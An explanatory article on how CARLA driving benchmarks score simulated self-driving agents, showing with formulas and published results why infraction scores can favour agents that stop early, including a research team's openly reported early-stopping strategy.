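# Infraction scores as a misleading measure of safety in driving evaluations

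## How is a simulated driving agent scored?

An infraction score measures how cleanly self-driving software drove a test route. It starts at 1 and shrinks each time the software hits something or breaks a traffic rule. Researchers multiply it by the percentage of the route that the car covered and rank competing systems by the product. But a car that stops halfway has met only some of the hazards on its route, so its infraction score can be higher than that of a car that drove just as well and kept going. How much this distorts a ranking depends on the scoring details. The best-documented case is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that research groups have used since 2017 to compare their systems.

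### The simulator and its routes

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for testing in simulation. Even one robotic car takes more money and staff than most research groups have, and some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. The CARLA simulator is built on a commercial game engine. A server simulates a town with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather. The agent, the software that drives the car under test, connects to the server, receives camera images and other sensor readings, and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands.

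The server moves the car according to those commands, so this is closed-loop evaluation, meaning that the agent's actions change what happens next, as they do on a road. If the agent brakes late, the next image shows the pedestrian closer. An alternative that is easier to run is open-loop evaluation, which replays a recorded drive and measures how far the agent's planned path is from the human driver's. Steering errors can't accumulate in a replay, because the recording puts the car back on the human's path in each frame. An agent that steers slightly wrong at every moment therefore never ends up on the pavement.

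*Bench2Drive* (2024) argues that path errors and collision rates on a replay cannot fully reflect how an algorithm drives, and partly for this reason it introduced a closed-loop test of 220 short CARLA routes. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that benchmarks made from real recordings are either open-loop or test only the planning part of an agent, which is given a perfect picture of its surroundings. Closed-loop benchmarks for agents that must drive from raw sensor data therefore have to use simulators.

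A CARLA route is a list of map points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, that leads from a start to a destination. The organisers place scenarios along the route. These are staged traffic situations that begin when the car reaches a certain spot. In one, roadworks block the lane and the agent has to pull out into oncoming traffic and merge back. In another, a pedestrian steps into the road just as the agent finishes a turn. According to Zimmerlin and colleagues, the 20 current public validation routes average 12.39 km and have around 100 scenarios each, drawn from 38 types.

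### From infractions to a driving score

The organisation behind the CARLA simulator runs a public ranking, the CARLA Leaderboard. Research groups upload an agent, and a test server runs it on secret routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define three numbers for each route $i$.

Route completion (RC), written $R_i$, is the percentage of the route's distance that the agent covers. The infraction score (IS), which CARLA calls the infraction penalty and writes $P_i$, comes from the infractions, the recorded faults such as a collision or a red light run. Each kind of infraction $j$ has a factor $p_j$ below 1, and the score takes that factor once for every time the infraction occurs:

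$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of kind $j$ on route $i$. The driving score (DS) of the route is the product $R_i P_i$, with a maximum of 100.

| Infraction | Factor in Leaderboard 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
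| Scenario timeout (four minutes stuck in one scenario) | 0.70 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | down to 0.70, depending on the gap |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

CARLA reduces the infraction score by the share of the route driven off-road, rather than by a fixed factor, so the agent gets no credit for that distance.

An agent on a 10 km route covers 8 km, hits one car, scrapes one pole and runs one red light. Its route completion is 80. Its infraction score is 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.273, and its driving score is 80 × 0.273 = 21.8. If the agent also hits a pedestrian, the infraction score halves to 0.137 and the driving score falls by about 11 points to 10.9. If that collision were the only infraction, the driving score would fall by 40 points, from 80 to 40. The number of points lost to an infraction therefore depends on the agent's remaining score, and late in a bad run even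 a serious collision lowers the score very little.

### What ends a route early

The Leaderboard 2.0 rules list five events that shut a route down, after which the server moves on to the next one:

- the agent strays more than 30 metres from the route;
- the agent takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time, and so counts as blocked;
- the agent and the simulator lose contact for 60 seconds;
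- the route as a whole takes too long;
- the agent's own code produces an error.

None of the five has a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which cover the versions before and after, give the same list, also without penalty factors. Under these rules, the agent gets no credit for the distance it did not drive and keeps the infraction score it had when the route closed.

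A sample result on the Leaderboard 2.0 page suggests that leaving the route does not lower the infraction score. The agent ran a red light and then left the route, and the file counts two infractions. Route completion is 25.4, the infraction score 0.8 and the driving score 20.32. The example probably contains an error, because the listed factor for a red light is 0.70, while 0.8 is the factor for a stop sign. Even so, 0.8 is too high to include a second penalty on top of the one for the red light. Similarly, *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) defines the infraction score for its own tests as the product of the factors for the three kinds of collision and for red lights, with no term for leaving the route, timing out or getting blocked.

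Two penalties in the table concern slow or stationary cars, but they mostly do not affect an agent that simply stops. The server applies the slow-driving penalty each time the agent completes a quarter of the route, so an agent that halts after a tenth of the way never reaches the first check. The scenario timeout is for situations that can hold a car up indefinitely. After four minutes, the simulator applies the factor of 0.70 and clears the way so that the car can continue. Going by the published limits, however, an agent that sits motionless in front of the obstacle would count as blocked after three minutes, and its route would end a minute before the penalty would apply.

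Software failures can be scored more harshly in practice than the written rules suggest. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, resubmitted the released code of several leading agents to the Leaderboard 1.0 server. One of them, LAV, ran out of graphics memory from route 53 onwards. The server gave no warning and recorded a driving score of 0 for every route on which the software crashed. LAV averaged 25, whereas its developers had reported 62. The zeros come from the distance factor in the driving score, since an agent whose software crashes before it moves covers no distance.

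### Averages over routes and rates per kilometre

The ranking uses each agent's driving score, averaged over all routes as an arithmetic mean. CARLA averages route completion and the infraction score in the same way, and warns that the mean driving score is not the product of the other two means. For example, an agent might complete one route with an infraction score of 0.2, then stop after 20% of another with an infraction score of 1.0. Its driving score is 20 on each route, so its mean driving score is 20. But its mean route completion is 60 and its mean infraction score is 0.6, which multiply to 36.

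The gap has an exact form. For any set of routes,

$$\overline{RP} = \bar{R}\,\bar{P} + \mathrm{cov}(R,P),$$

where the bars denote means and the last term is the covariance, which is negative when the routes that the agent drives furthest are also those with the lowest infraction scores. Published results contain this pattern. On Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, Chitta and colleagues measured an agent called WOR at a mean route completion of 48.47 and a mean infraction score of 0.56. These multiply to about 27, yet WOR's driving score was 20.53. Their own agent, TransFuser, covered 93% of the distance on average, and there the product (46.7) and the driving score (47.3) nearly agree. A reader who sees only the two component means will tend to overrate an agent that often fails to finish.

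CARLA also reports infractions per kilometre. Chitta and colleagues write this infraction rate as

$$\text{infraction rate} = \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of infractions on route $i$ and $k_i$ the distance in kilometres that the agent actually drove there. The rate differs from the infraction score in more than its unit. It pools all routes, so a route that the agent abandons after 300 metres barely affects it, whereas in the mean driving score that route weighs as much as any other. It ignores severity, so a pedestrian and a red light count the same unless the author lists them separately. And it includes the events that the infraction score leaves out: Chitta and colleagues count route deviations, timeouts and blocked vehicles among their infractions per kilometre.

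Driving scores and per-kilometre infraction rates can rank agents in opposite orders. On Longest6, TransFuser hit other vehicles 2.45 times per kilometre and WOR 1.05 times, but TransFuser's driving score was more than double WOR's. WOR ran eight times as many red lights per kilometre and left the route 0.88 times per kilometre, which ended many of its runs early, while TransFuser never left the route. Per-kilometre figures from the Leaderboard server need more caution than those researchers compute on their own machines. Jaeger and colleagues report that the Leaderboard 1.0 server was known to calculate its secondary metrics incorrectly and that papers usually omitted those metrics.

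### From distances to a single score

When Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced CARLA in 2017, they reported results in two tables, with no combined score. The first gave the percentage of trips on which an agent reached its goal within a time limit, set at the time the shortest path would take at 10 km/h. Infractions did not end a trip or count against it. The second gave the average distance driven between infractions of each of five kinds: entering the opposite lane, mounting the pavement, and hitting a static object, a car or a pedestrian. A long violation counted once for every two seconds, so ten seconds on the pavement counted as five infractions.

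Those tables already showed that a poor driver could have a good safety figure. On the hardest task, in a town that the agents had not trained in, an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) reached its goal on 2% of trips, compared with 38% for an agent trained to imitate human drivers and 24% for a conventional system built from separate modules. But the reinforcement-learning agent drove 2.55 km per pedestrian collision, against 1.88 km for the imitator and 1.40 km for the modular system. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that the large penalty for such collisions during training might explain this. The agent hit cars and static objects more often than either rival, so it was no safer in general. CARLA (2018) kept the same unit in a later driving benchmark and reported that, over three runs in the new town, the reinforcement-learning agent drove 2.0 ± 0.3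 km per pedestrian collision.

Leaderboard 1.0 replaced the pair of tables with the product of route completion and infraction score. It used the same factors for collisions, red lights and stop signs as version 2.0, but had no penalties for slow driving, emergency vehicles or scenario timeouts. Its routes were short, averaging 1.7 km according to Chitta and colleagues. The server ran each agent on ten routes in two secret towns, five times in each of two kinds of weather, for a total of 100 runs. Jaeger and colleagues note that driving scores on this leaderboard rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years.

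Leaderboard 2.0 was introduced with the 2023 competition, for which MattRoweEAIF (2023), in *CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge 2023, online event and announcements*, promised new regions, new routes and a wider range of traffic scenarios. Scores then fell sharply. CarLLaVA had the best driving score, 6.9, among the secret-test entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues compared in late 2024. Harder scenarios explain part of the drop, but longer routes also lower scores because each collision with a vehicle multiplies the infraction score by 0.60. An agent that hits another vehicle once per kilometre has about two collisions on a typical Leaderboard 1.0 route, for an infraction score of 0.36. On a 12 km validation route, the same agent has twelve collisions and an infraction score of about 0.002.

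Version 2.1, released in March 2025, keeps the driving score as a product but replaces the chain of factors with a fraction that falls more slowly as infractions add up. CARLA said it made the change because participants had found that they scored best by ending their runs early. The organisers advise against comparing scores between 2.0 and 2.1. Researchers still emphasise the driving score. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) calls it the main metric in CARLA and, for the short routes of Bench2Drive, also reports a success rate, which is the share of routes that an agent finishes without a counted infraction.

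## How can infraction figures improve when an agent fails to finish?

An agent's expected number of infractions is its infraction rate multiplied by the distance it drives. An agent that averages half an infraction per kilometre will commit about five on a 10 km route. If its software fails after 2 km, it will commit about one, even though it drove no better. Statisticians call the distance driven, or the number of hazards met, the exposure. An unfinished run has less exposure than a finished run of the same route, which improves some infraction figures but can worsen others.

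### Counts and the infraction score

The infraction score falls with exposure because it depends on a count. Zimmerlin and colleagues express this through an infraction coefficient $I$, the factor by which the score is expected to shrink over one kilometre:

$$I = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}, \qquad \text{infraction score after } d \text{ km} \approx I^{\,d}$$

Here $p_j$ is the penalty factor, as before, and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of kind $j$ that the agent commits in $d$ kilometres. Suppose the only infractions the agent above commits are collisions with other vehicles, each of which multiplies its infraction score by 0.60. Its coefficient is $0.60^{0.5}$, or 0.77. Its infraction score is about 0.60 after 2 km and 0.08 after 10 km.

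Multiplying by route completion doesn't always make up for this. The agent's driving score is 12 (20 × 0.60) if it breaks down at 2 km, but 8 (100 × 0.08) if it finishes. *PlanT 2.0* notes more generally that, at a constant infraction rate, the driving score can fall as route completion rises, and that the effect is strongest on long routes.

The infraction score never rises during a drive, even if the agent drives cleanly after an infraction. An agent that stops therefore has an infraction score at least as high as if it had continued. This is also true of the formula CARLA adopted for Leaderboard 2.1, because infractions add to its denominator and nothing subtracts from it.

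### Rates and the order of the hazards

Dividing infractions by distance driven corrects for unfinished routes if hazards are spread evenly along the route. The expected number of infractions is then proportional to the expected distance driven, whatever makes the agent stop, as long as the agent cannot foresee its next infraction. Over many runs, total infractions divided by total kilometres approaches the agent's true rate.

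Real routes have easy and hard stretches. On a 10 km route, an agent might commit 0.1 infractions per kilometre for the first 8 km and 2 per kilometre for the last 2 km. If it finishes, it can expect 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 infractions, or 0.48 per kilometre. If it stops at 8 km, it can expect 0.8 infractions, or 0.10 per kilometre. Stopping early lowers its rate by almost four fifths, even though it drives the first 8 km the same way in both cases.

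The result depends on where the hard part of the route is. In the table, the location of the hazards varies, but the total difficulty of the route stays the same. The two scores are calculated on the assumption that every infraction is a collision with a vehicle and that the agent has exactly the average number of them.

| Position of the hard stretch | Agent stops at | Expected infractions | Infractions per km | Infraction score | Driving score |
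|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 10 km (finish) | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Last 2 km | 8 km | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 53 |
| None, hazards evenly spread | 8 km | 3.8 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 11 |
| First 2 km | 8 km | 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 8 |

In all three unfinished runs the count is lower and the infraction score higher than for the finished run. The infraction rate falls in one, stays the same in another and rises in the third. In general, the rate over the whole route is a weighted average of the rates before and after the stopping point $s$ on a route of length $L$:

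$$r_{\text{whole}} = \frac{s}{L}\,r_{\text{before}} + \left(1-\frac{s}{L}\right) r_{\text{after}}$$

Stopping early lowers an agent's measured infraction rate if, and only if, the road it skips is harder for that agent than the road it has driven.

Difficulty varies a good deal on CARLA routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their agent TF++, a descendant of TransFuser, on the short routes of Bench2Drive, each of which contains one staged situation. It succeeded on 83% of the routes that required emergency braking and 40% of those that required giving way. On a long route, TF++ would look safer if it broke down before the give-way situations than if it broke down after them. TransFuser's collisions were also concentrated in certain situations. Chitta and colleagues found that it failed at merging into dense traffic on multi-lane highways. The few routes with such merges produced more than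 20 vehicle collisions, which strongly affected its overall collision rate. A version of TransFuser that broke down before reaching the highway would have had a much better rate.

### Very short drives and averages over routes

A rate also becomes unreliable when the distance is tiny. An agent that hits a car after 100 metres and then stops has a rate of 10 collisions per kilometre. If it stops just before the car, its rate is zero. Neither rate is strong evidence of how the agent drives. An agent that never moves has no rate, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

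The size of the distortion depends on how the evaluator combines the routes. Suppose an agent commits 5 infractions on a 10 km route and then stops after 100 clean metres on another. Pooling the routes gives 5 infractions in 10.1 km, or 0.50 per kilometre. Averaging the two separate rates, 0.5 and 0, gives 0.25, so one failed start halves the figure. If the agent instead has one collision in those 100 metres, the pooled rate is 0.59, while the average of the separate rates, 0.5 and 10, is 5.25. If collisions happen at random and each one disables the car, the average of the per-route rates has no finite expected value, because crashes in the first few metres produce very high rates. Pooling still recovers the true rate. Chitta and colleagues pool, whereas CARLA describes its global figures only as events per kilometre, without specifying how the routes are combined.

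The infraction score has a related weakness, because a collision that leaves the car stuck also protects the agent from later penalties. Under the Leaderboard 2.0 factors, an agent that gets permanently stuck at its first collision with a vehicle keeps an infraction score of 0.60, whether it crashed after 100 metres or 5 km. However, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) argues that a good score on Leaderboard 2.1 requires fewer collisions, partly because collisions interrupt an agent's progress.

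Averaging the score over routes adds another distortion, because an agent's first infractions on a route lower its score the most. If an agent has four vehicle collisions on each of two routes, both infraction scores are 0.13, and so is the mean. If all eight collisions happen on one route, the scores are 0.02 and 1, and the mean is 0.51. An agent that fails to start on some routes and crashes repeatedly on others therefore gets a higher mean than one that spreads the same collisions evenly.

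Collision counts and infraction scores disagree slightly in some published results. Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 1.87 collisions per kilometre over 90 km for an agent called VLAAD and 1.65 over 98 km for a TF++ baseline, or about 168 and 161 collisions in total. VLAAD still has the higher infraction score, 0.187 against 0.182. Its shorter driving distance can't explain this by itself, since it had more collisions in total, but the cause could be that its collisions were less evenly spread over the routes, or that the agents differed in other infractions. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance. A variant called VLAAD-MIL gives much better evidence of an improvement, because it drove further than either agent (104 km) with fewer collisions per kilometre (1.61) and a higher infraction score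 (0.217).

### Endings that the score leaves out

When an agent's runs mostly end because it leaves the route, times out or gets blocked, it has fewer chances to commit infractions. These endings have no penalty factor, so the agent loses credit only for the distance it didn't drive.

On Longest6, WOR covered about half as much of the distance as TransFuser but has the better infraction score, 0.56 against 0.50. The rates that Chitta and colleagues list for collisions and red lights, the infractions that enter the score, add up to 2.88 per kilometre for WOR and 2.71 for TransFuser. Adding route deviations, timeouts and blocked vehicles raises the totals to 4.04 for WOR and 2.87 for TransFuser, which makes WOR's rate about 40% higher.

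Severity also matters, because WOR's most common infraction, running a red light, has a milder penalty than the vehicle collisions that make up most of TransFuser's. Weighting the scored infractions per kilometre by the official factors gives infraction coefficients of about 0.28 for WOR and 0.26 for TransFuser, so WOR is still very slightly ahead. Most of its lead in the infraction score therefore disappears when the two agents are compared over the same distance, and the score leaves out the failures in which WOR is far worse.

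### Short drives in published results

The most extreme comparison comes from Zimmerlin and colleagues (2024), who ran two agents on the long validation routes in Town13, one of CARLA's simulated towns. UniAD is a neural network that drives from camera images. PDM-Lite is a rule-based expert that gets information about surrounding traffic directly from the simulator, and researchers use it to generate training data for other agents.

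| | UniAD | PDM-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 1.42% | 92.35% |
| Infraction score | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Driving score | 0.23 | 40.20 |
| Infraction coefficient | 0.30 | 0.65 |

UniAD has a better infraction score than the expert, but on these routes of about 12 km it drove 176 metres on average and the expert about 11.4 km, or 65 times as far. The routes have a staged situation every 124 metres on average, so UniAD typically met one or two of them and the expert more than ninety. Each infraction score is roughly what an agent would get for one and a half vehicle collisions, which works out to about 8 collisions per kilometre for UniAD and 0.14 for the expert. This conversion is rough, because different mean collision counts can produce the same mean score, but the two rates differ by a factor of more than fifty, which leaves a wide margin for error.

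The infraction coefficient, which adjusts for distance, puts the expert ahead. (Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated this row with penalty factors a fifth the size of the official ones, so its values are not comparable with the infraction scores above them.) But UniAD's coefficient of 0.30 is probably still too high. Multiplying it by UniAD's route completion of 1.42 gives 0.43, whereas Zimmerlin and colleagues report a mean of 0.00 for the product of the two measures. These figures can differ this much only if the coefficient was high on the routes where UniAD covered almost no distance. Most likely, UniAD got stuck at the start of some routes without committing an infraction. Each of those routes would have a perfect coefficient of 1, and three in ten of them would be enough for an average of 0.30 even if the coefficient was close to zero everywhere else. Averaging over routes can therefore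 make an agent that fails to finish look safer, even when the measure corrects for distance.

Bench2Drive offers a check, because its routes are only about 150 metres long, close to the distance UniAD drove in Town13. When both drove nearly the same distance, UniAD completed 16% of the routes without a counted infraction and the expert completed 92%. The infraction score can also change this much for the same agent. TF++'s score rose from 0.04 to 0.43 in Town13 when its developers made it stop after about a kilometre.

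Among entries on the secret test routes of Leaderboard 2.0, the differences in distance are smaller, but they can still change which agent has the higher infraction score. Kyber-E2E scored 0.50 after covering 8.5% of the distance, and CarLLaVA scored 0.42 after 18.1%. If CarLLaVA had stopped at 8.5% and had accumulated penalties at the same average rate, its score would have been about $0.42^{8.5/18.1}$, or 0.67.

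The same calculation helps with a harder case, in which a change makes an agent more careful but also less likely to finish. Chitta and colleagues gave TransFuser a safety check that overrides its driving if its laser scanner detects something in a small area in front of the car. They first used the check only when the car was creeping forward after a long standstill, then applied it to all driving.

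| TransFuser, single model | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6, check while creeping | 91.0 | 0.46 | 42.5 |
| Longest6, check at all times | 90.7 | 0.55 | 49.5 |
| Leaderboard 1.0, check while creeping | 73.8 | 0.68 | 50.6 |
| Leaderboard 1.0, check at all times | 58.6 | 0.77 | 41.9 |

The infraction score rose by 0.09 on both Longest6 and the leaderboard. On Longest6, where the researchers had tuned the check, the agent drove as far as before, so lower exposure can't explain the gain. On the leaderboard it drove about a fifth less, which alone would have raised the infraction score from 0.68 to about 0.74, two thirds of the gain. For a variant called Latent TransFuser, the leaderboard infraction score rose from 0.51 to 0.72 while route completion fell from 87 to 72. Lower exposure explains only about 0.06 of that 0.21 rise, so most of the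 improvement looks real. These estimates are crude, and scores vary a lot between runs. The same TransFuser model, evaluated three times on Longest6, had driving scores between 44 and 59.

### Agents with disrupted cameras

Security researchers alter an agent's camera images to see how badly it then drives. Their results include many unfinished runs by agents known to be impaired. These agents mostly still have poor infraction figures, which suggests that failing to finish does not always improve those figures.

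Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called SimLingo on ten Bench2Drive routes, once undisturbed and then under six kinds of disruption, in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The table lists the disruptions by the distance the agent covered. The collision rates are estimates that assume 150-metre routes.

| Condition | Route completion | Collisions per route | Collisions per km (estimate) | Routes on which the agent got blocked |
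|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Disruption A | 42.3% | 2.7 | 43 | 70% |
| Disruption B | 23.1% | 2.4 | 69 | 70% |
| Disruption C | 17.3% | 1.5 | 58 | 60% |
| Disruption D | 10.6% | 1.4 | 88 | 50% |
| Disruption E | 5.1% | 0.6 | 78 | 70% |
| Disruption F | 0% | 0 | undefined | 100% |

Collisions rose in five of the six cases, even though the agent drove less than half the distance. Disruption shortens the drive but also raises the number of infractions per unit of distance, so the total falls only if the distance shrinks by a larger factor than the rate grows. SimLingo had no collisions when undisturbed, so a disrupted version could at best match it. Under disruption F, the car never moved, and its collision count and off-road share were both zero, the same as for the undisturbed agent.

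Exposure matters more when the disrupted runs are compared with one another. Collisions per route fall at every step from A to F, as does the distance covered. Of the five conditions in which the car moved, A therefore looks the most dangerous and E the least, but per kilometre A has the lowest collision rate and E the second highest. Zeng and colleagues warn that route completion can also mislead on its own, and they separate "static freezing", in which the agent mostly gets blocked, from disruptions that force it into dangerous manoeuvres. They note that a 100% blocked rate guarantees zero collisions when the car stalls at the start. Off-road driving does not follow distance in the same way. It is worst under C, at 40%, compared with 15% under A, so the choice of infraction also affects which disruption looks worst.

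*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) gives results for individual runs, so readers can see how each one ended. The researchers tested TransFuser and another agent, Interfuser, on a single 1,130-metre route from Longest6, using the Leaderboard 1.0 rules. Each agent drove the route once undisturbed and under 18 disruption settings. The table shows both undisturbed runs and every disrupted run that did not finish.

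| Run | Route completion | Collisions and red lights | Infraction score | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, undisturbed | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | finished |
| TransFuser, disrupted | 0.26% | 0 | 1.0 | blocked |
| TransFuser, disrupted | 69.9% | 0 | 1.0 | timed out |
| TransFuser, disrupted | 38.0% | 7 | 0.03 | blocked |
| TransFuser, disrupted | 64.8% | 14 | 0.002 | blocked |
| Interfuser, undisturbed | 74.2% | 0 | 1.0 | timed out |
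| Interfuser, disrupted | 9.2% | 3 | 0.16 | blocked |
| Interfuser, disrupted | 74.7% | 2 | 0.35 | timed out |

Two of TransFuser's four unfinished runs have perfect infraction scores, and the other two have the lowest scores of all its runs. Of its 14 completed runs under disruption, two had no infractions, and the other 12 had one to six infractions and infraction scores from 0.05 to 0.60.

The run that ended at 0.26% of the route had an infraction score of 1.0, but it covered only about three metres. An agent that averaged ten infractions per kilometre would still have a 97% chance of committing none over that distance. The infraction score also doesn't account for the car's position in its lane, which was on average 1.04 metres from the centre, compared with 0.23 metres in the undisturbed run. The run with 14 infractions had an infraction score of 0.002. The combined driving score did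 register both runs as failures, at 0.26 and 0.13 respectively.

Interfuser's undisturbed run is a less obvious case and closer to what happens in ordinary evaluations, because nobody had interfered with the agent. According to Sahu and colleagues, it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time with about 290 metres to go. It had no infractions in the 74% of the route it covered. Under disruption it finished 16 of 18 runs, and 13 of those 16 had at least one infraction, with infraction scores between 0.13 and 0.70. Disruption may have made the agent drive worse, as these scores suggest, but one infraction-free run over part of the route is weak evidence for that. The 16 completed runs averaged 1.25 infractions each. If the undisturbed agent were just as prone to infractions, and they were equally likely anywhere on the route, it would have had about a 40% chance of reaching the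 74% mark without one.

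## How much does stopping early raise a driving score, and did competitors do it?

Stopping early raises an agent's driving score only if the infractions it avoids would have lowered the score more than the extra distance would have raised it. Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated this break-even point, tested the result on their agent TF++, and used it in the 2024 CARLA Challenge, a competition on the Leaderboard 2.0 test server.

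### The best distance to drive

Take a route of $L$ kilometres, of which the agent drives a fraction $x$. Its route completion is $100x$. Its infraction score after $xL$ kilometres is about $I^{xL}$, where $I$ is the agent's infraction coefficient. The expected driving score is therefore

$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

This is highest where the derivative of its logarithm is zero:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln DS(x) = \frac{1}{x} + L\ln I = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^{*} = -\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

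The term $1/x$ is the proportional gain from driving further, and it shrinks as the agent drives. After 1 km, another 100 metres adds 10% to the agent's route completion, but after 10 km it adds only 1%. The term $L\ln I$, which is negative, is the proportional loss from infractions. It stays the same because each infraction multiplies the whole score by a fixed factor. The agent does best to stop when the gain has fallen to the size of the loss.

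If $x^{*}$ is 1 or more, the agent should finish the route, so stopping early raises the score only if $I$ is below $e^{-1/L}$. The secret test routes average 10.295 km, so the threshold is 0.907. If an agent's only infractions are collisions with other vehicles, its $I$ falls below this threshold when it has more than about two collisions per route, or one every five kilometres. Even the expert PDM-Lite comes close, with roughly 0.14 collisions per kilometre, or 1.7 on an average validation route.

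TF++ was far below the threshold. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated its coefficient at 0.43, equivalent to 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre, from its infractions on the validation routes. The table shows the formula's results for this value.

| TF++ stops after | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9 | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.18 km (best) | 11.5 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
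| 1.5 km | 14.6 | 0.28 | 4.1 |
| 3 km | 29.1 | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 5 km | 48.6 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 km (finish) | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Stopping slightly before or after the best point barely changes the score. Because $L$ and $I$ were only estimates, the researchers made TF++ stop after 1.5 km in the competition, which by the formula gives a score about 3% below the best possible.

The strategy is also easy to carry out. The best stopping distance, $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, is the same for every route longer than that. It also doesn't depend on earlier infractions, because a past collision lowers the scores for stopping and continuing by the same factor. A team only needs to track the distance driven, which TF++ did with its speed sensor.

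A competitor that drives the full route is at a large disadvantage. If it had one vehicle collision per kilometre, 40% fewer than TF++, the formula would give it a driving score of 0.5 on a 10.295 km route, compared with 4.2 for TF++ with early stopping. To match that score without stopping early, it would have to cut its collisions to 0.6 per kilometre. Zimmerlin and colleagues write that the scoring rule forces participants to stop early to remain competitive, and this calculation supports their claim for agents of this quality.

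If all agents stop at their own best distance, the driving score still ranks them reasonably. Each has an expected infraction score of $1/e$, or 0.37, so its driving score is proportional to the distance it drives. Agents with fewer penalties per kilometre can drive further before they should stop, so they score higher.

*SimLingo* (2025), from the developers of CarLLaVA, notes that the trade-off arises only on long routes. On Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, the threshold for $I$ is about 0.001, so stopping early would raise the score only for an agent with more than 13 vehicle collisions per kilometre.

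### What TF++ gained in practice

Zimmerlin and colleagues ran TF++ with and without early stopping on the 20 validation routes in Town13 and evaluated each version three times. They did this for one agent trained on data from all towns and another trained without Town13. Their original challenge report contains an earlier test on the same routes.

| Agent | Stops early | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score | Infraction coefficient (rescaled) |
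|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, all towns | no | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| TF++, all towns | yes | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 | 0.18 |
| TF++, without Town13 | no | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| TF++, without Town13 | yes | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 | 0.12 |
| TF++, earlier test | no | 70.1 | 0.04 | 0.70 | – |
| TF++, earlier test | yes | 8.0 | 0.59 | 4.81 | – |

Early stopping multiplied the driving score by 5.3 for the agent that had trained on all towns, by 3.5 for the agent that had not trained on Town13, and by almost 7 in the earlier test. Zimmerlin and colleagues state that the increase does not reflect any improvement in driving behaviour.

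Both publications give the stopping distance as 1 km, but the later results fit a longer one. In the earlier test, a 1 km limit produced a route completion of 8.0%, as expected on routes averaging 12.39 km. The later route completion of 11.47% corresponds to about 1.4 km, so the limit was probably the 1.5 km that the team used in the competition.

These gains are large but far smaller than the formula implies. With a coefficient of 0.43 on a 10.295 km route, the formula predicts that stopping at the best point raises the driving score about 250-fold. Its prediction for the agent that stops is roughly right (4.2, against a measured 5.10), but its prediction for the agent that continues is much too low (0.02, against a measured 0.96). The difference in route length doesn't explain this underestimate, because the validation routes are longer than the test routes and should have produced even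 lower scores.

Part of the reason is that the formula applies the penalty for an average number of infractions to every run. The number actually varies, and runs with few infractions raise the mean score by more than runs with many lower it. If TF++ hits other vehicles at random, an average of 1.65 times per kilometre, its expected score for the whole route is 0.11 instead of 0.02. Its best stopping distance becomes 1.5 km, with an expected score of 5.4. Allowing for chance therefore reduces the gain from stopping early from 250-fold to about 50-fold.

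Even without a stopping rule, TF++ failed to finish many of its routes, which accidentally gave it some of the benefit of stopping early. It covered 68.53% of the distance on average. Its mean route completion multiplied by its mean infraction score is 2.7, nearly three times its mean driving score of 0.96, because its better infraction scores came mostly from runs that ended early. Two or three of its 60 runs could account for the whole mean infraction score of 0.04 if they ended almost at once without an infraction.

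Finally, the formula assumes that infractions are equally likely everywhere, which is so far from true on some benchmarks that the formula gives a poor stopping point. TransFuser's coefficient of about 0.26 on Longest6 would put its best stopping point at 0.74 km, about halfway along an average route. If it had stopped halfway, its score could not have exceeded 50, and it would have needed a first half almost free of infractions on every route to beat the 47.3 it scored by driving on. Because the few routes with highway merges produced so many of its collisions, most of its routes had far fewer infractions than its average rate suggests.

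### Did TF++ drive better per kilometre when it stopped early?

When the agents drove shorter distances, the infraction coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.18 for the one that had trained on all towns and from 0.04 to 0.12 for the other. The coefficient is supposed to correct for distance, so it should not have changed much.

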